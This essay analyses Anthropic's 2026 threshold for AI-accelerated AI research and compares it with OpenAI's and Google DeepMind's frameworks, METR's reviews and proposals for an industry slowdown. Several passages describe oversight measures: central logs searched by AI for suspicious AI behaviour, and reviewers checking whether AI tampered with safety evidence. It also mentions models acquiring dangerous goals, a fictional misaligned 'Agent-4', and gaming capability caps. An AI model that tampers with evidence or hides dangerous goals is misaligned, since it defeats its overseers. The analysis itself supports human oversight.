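The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on 8 July 2026 covers AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic checks for this only in AI research, which probably suits AI's current strengths and is easier to assess.

One is full substitution, where Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. A company at that point would be roughly at the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone.

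The other is "dramatic acceleration", which could come much earlier. Anthropic has to observe or expect its models' overall capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace also has to be twice the fastest that Anthropic has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help. This second condition prevents one slow year from making ordinary progress look like a doubling.

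In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold, which is two normal years of growth in one. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, as much as in three normal years. Cotra's formula gives the same answer when software supplies half of all progress.

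There is also an attribution test. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff, more chips or generally better productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. It must also seem likely that the trend would bring even greater acceleration if it continued. This is a fairly low bar, because automation only has to be a plausible cause and doesn't have to be the only one.

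In July, Anthropic decided that a company doesn't meet the threshold if its progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI, because the pace might stay where it is. Google DeepMind's October report described roughly this situation, with AI writing most of the code and no significant speed-up. Such a company could hand more and more of its research to AI without meeting the threshold until AI was close to replacing the whole research staff. Anthropic had already revised the definition in April, and it admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

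### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

Anthropic disclosed its position in the prospectus for its share sale, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened once and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold.

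Anthropic based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had concluded in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the two are consistent, since the system card covers a single model and the decision concerns where the company's research is heading.

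Cotra compared METR's findings with the wording of the policy and concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The argument is strong on attribution, because METR thought AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration and the policy requires only that a large role be plausible. It is weaker on pace, because METR's main public estimate fell slightly short of a doubling and was very uncertain. METR also compared the past year with an average over the previous 19 months, while the policy requires twice the *fastest* sustained rate.

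Anthropic didn't have to settle that question, because the policy lets it act on an expected doubling. Zinner considers this reasonable because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof would always decide late. But outsiders can't check the expectation, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

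### What the threshold requires

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. The company plans to fund unconventional security research into defending against the world's best-resourced attackers. Under a goal it calls "eyes on everything", it also plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems, and training data that conflicts with Claude's published constitution. It will examine its models' tendencies systematically, partly by studying their internal workings.

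Another item on the list is for Anthropic to get better at breaking its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed a version of this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after building an automated attacker and comparing it with bug bounties held between April and September. That version covered only safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, so it is narrower than the threshold calls for.

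Anthropic must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold. The reviewer gets an almost complete version and has 30 days to comment publicly. It isn't clear how this applies after the November announcement, because the rule refers to a *model* that crosses the threshold, and Anthropic hasn't named one.

A separate list describes what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do at this point. Developers should be able to argue convincingly that a team backed by a leading state couldn't steal their models' weights, and that no insider, including the chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe. They should also show that their models didn't pick up dangerous goals in training. Anthropic warns that AI may by then be doing much of the research behind such arguments, so reviewers should consider whether it has tampered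 with the evidence. AI already has a small part in this work, as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

Anthropic doesn't promise to follow the industry list on its own. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the company activated part of its policy just before its shares began trading on 19 November. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version of the policy as current.

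According to *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), Anthropic told investors that it has no plans to let Claude design and build new frontier models without substantial human supervision and understanding, even if that becomes technically possible. It is considering making its policy stricter to preserve human control. Such a rule would apply only at the very end of the process of automating research, because researchers who work ten times as fast with AI are still supervising it, at least formally.

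### METR's reviews of the risk reports

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and METR has reviewed parts of two of them. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating an important field. It did not agree with the report's argument, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone.

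Some of METR's complaints were about Anthropic's staff survey, which had counted a missing answer as a "no". More importantly, METR said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. By autumn, METR was mainly investigating this possibility at Anthropic. METR had also asked for evidence that would give earlier warning than surveys, and by August Anthropic was citing leading indicators of its pace.

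METR had much less freedom when it reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR kept all its conclusions. Under terms Anthropic announced in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it can no longer veto METR's reports but can still require narrow redactions.

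METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Its review came out on 5 November but covered the models of 15 July. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking those models hadn't crossed it.

The public learned in November that the threshold might have been crossed in July. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, the best models' time horizons would have doubled by then. Outside review made Anthropic's account more accurate but came too late to serve as a warning.

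### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. Semafor describes the old version as a binary trigger, under which Anthropic would stop training an AI that reached a certain level of capability unless the company could be sure the AI would be safe. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, which separates the company's plans from its advice to the industry (Anthropic, 2026).

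Anthropic's reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If careful companies paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The old pledge was also less binding than it looked, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

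Anthropic still makes some conditional promises. It will delay development if it has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The delay lasts until the company can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them and delay its own work until it has done so. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations.

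The promise to delay when ahead will probably never apply. Companies keep their best models secret, so it is hard to imagine clear evidence about all of them. Lifland now thinks the leading company is more likely to have American rivals a month behind than to be far ahead of everyone.

In November, critics cited the change when they called Anthropic unsafe, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). On 18 November, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement condemning Anthropic for pursuing AI that can build itself. Techkoll names the psychologist Steven Pinker and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, among the signatories. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, who also signed, accuses Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable AI while telling potential investors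 that self-improving AI is their competitive advantage.

The prospectus gives this some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from it that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this plan fails.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is reasonable, because a company that stops alone gains only as much time as its lead allows. But the argument assumes that a pause would not change the competitors' speed. If OpenAI is hurrying partly because Anthropic is, or is learning from what Anthropic releases, a pause at Anthropic would slow OpenAI down too, though nobody has estimated by how much.

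### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI that improves itself. A model reaches one of them, "High", when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would, compared with how they worked in 2024. That level calls for stronger security.

A model reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI promises to stop further development at "Critical" until it has worked out adequate safeguards. As written, this is a much stronger promise than any Anthropic still makes, but the framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous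 system without comparable safeguards.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets separate levels for accelerating and automating AI research. AI reaches the acceleration level once it has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. The framework calls for tighter security at both levels, and Google DeepMind aims to review the safety case before using such models widely inside the company.

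*AI 2027* gives a rough idea of how much the choice of threshold matters. If algorithms supply half of all progress, speeding up algorithmic progress by a factor of *a* multiplies the overall pace by (1 + *a*)/2.

| In the story | Algorithmic progress | Overall pace | Threshold it would meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 3x | 2x | Anthropic's, for dramatic acceleration |
| June 2027 | 10x | 5.5x | OpenAI's fivefold pace, if it lasts |
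| September 2027 | 50x | 25.5x | OpenAI's superhuman research scientist |

Anthropic's threshold would give eight months' warning before Agent-4, the misaligned AI that outdoes every human researcher. The pace of progress would pass OpenAI's fivefold threshold in June, but it has to stay there for several months, so the company might not confirm that the threshold had been met until Agent-4 was already at work. OpenAI promises to halt at its threshold, but by then people may already depend on the AI they would have to stop using. Anthropic would get an earlier warning but has promised to do much less in response.

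### Proposals to slow the whole industry

A company may call for an industry-wide slowdown even if it won't slow down alone. In June 2026, Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark urged an industry-wide pause in the same post that reported the company's eightfold increase in code, according to Fortune (2026). On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that safety work could catch up, according to Chan and Huamani.

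METR's staff were at Anthropic when Amodei's essay appeared, and they concluded that the company was moving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic sees no contradiction between that speed and its plan for "pacing the frontier", because it has never offered to carry out most of the plan alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing the company to host embedded evaluators and making everything else in the plan conditional on the rest of the industry taking part.

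OpenAI made a more specific proposal on 30 November. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) also reports that the two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

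The suggested yardstick, from Pachocki, is perplexity. Its advantage is that it is a single number developers already track. Companies would have to agree on the test text and on the unit of measurement, because the unit changes the result. For example, if a model has a perplexity of 16 per word and its developer splits every word into two pieces, the same model's average perplexity per piece is only 4, because two choices among four are equivalent to one among 16.

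In December, Kaplan offered to work with OpenAI on the problem but objected to perplexity as a limit, because it misses what models learn from reinforcement learning and would push companies to do more such training. A company at the limit could keep improving its models at coding and research, the skills that matter for automation, without improving their text prediction.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A cap makes this worse because it gives companies a reason to want a low score, and making a model slightly bad at predicting a particular kind of text is much easier than making it good at everything. An agreed limit would probably need several measures, including some on which a company couldn't lower its score without losing abilities it wants to sell.

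The AI Futures Project's domestic plan would limit how companies use their chips rather than how well their models score on tests. Kokotajlo's version reserves 80% of computing power for customers, and the group has also suggested a cap on monthly risk. Both measures could take effect before models reach a capability threshold. But the group's request for an immediate pause depends on its forecast. Lifland and colleagues call a pause or substantial pacing "incredibly urgent" if a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is coming in 2027. Someone who expects one in 2032 could accept all their reasoning and see no need to pause this winter.

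The British government has proposed an international version with much looser terms. On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). The compact is much less demanding than the treaty in Plan A, but a summit sets a deadline, and governments often finish an agreement because one is approaching.

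### How much warning each trigger gives

The table compares the warning each measure would give if a SAR arrived at the end of 2027 or at the end of 2032. The times are rough and assume that nobody slows down in the meantime.

| Measure | What triggers it | SAR at the end of 2027 | SAR at the end of 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold | Pace, observed or expected | Almost 14 months, from November 2026 | About six years |
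| OpenAI's "Critical" level | Capability, or a fivefold pace | Little or none | Little or none, unless takeoff is slower |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Pace for acceleration, capability for automation | Unclear, as it reported no speed-up in October 2026 | Perhaps years, if progress speeds up gradually |
| Amodei's slowdown | Agreement across the industry; the aim is a slower pace | A year at most, if companies agreed now | Up to six years |
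| Altman and Brockman's limits | Measured capability | Months, if companies agree on limits early in 2027 | Enough for several limits, each with its own review |
| AI Futures Project's rule on chips | None; it applies once adopted | Depends on how soon Congress or regulators act | Up to six years, and a takeoff about twice as long |
| Manchester Compact | The G20's calendar in 2027 | Weeks or months | About five years |

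A later date helps most with measures that depend on agreement or are tied to calendar dates. Five more years would give diplomats time to turn a statement of principles into rules, and companies time to debate perplexity as a metric and find a better one. The same five years would do almost nothing for OpenAI's "Critical" level, which is so close to the milestone that delaying one delays the other. A slower takeoff or a lower threshold would help there.

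On its schedule of one risk report every three to six months, Anthropic would publish only two to four in the 14 months before the end of 2027. If the SAR came in February 2027, the median date in the AI Futures Project's filtered model, Anthropic might publish only one. In that case, an outside reviewer who took as long as METR did to review the July models would publish after the milestone.

If the milestone came in 2032, Anthropic would have declared dramatic acceleration six years early because of a wrong forecast. Its staff would have spent those years keeping exhaustive logs and checking each other's work to guard against a danger that hadn't arrived, while competitors with later thresholds did neither. The company revised its policy five times between February and July 2026, so it would have many chances to drop the precautions before they were needed.
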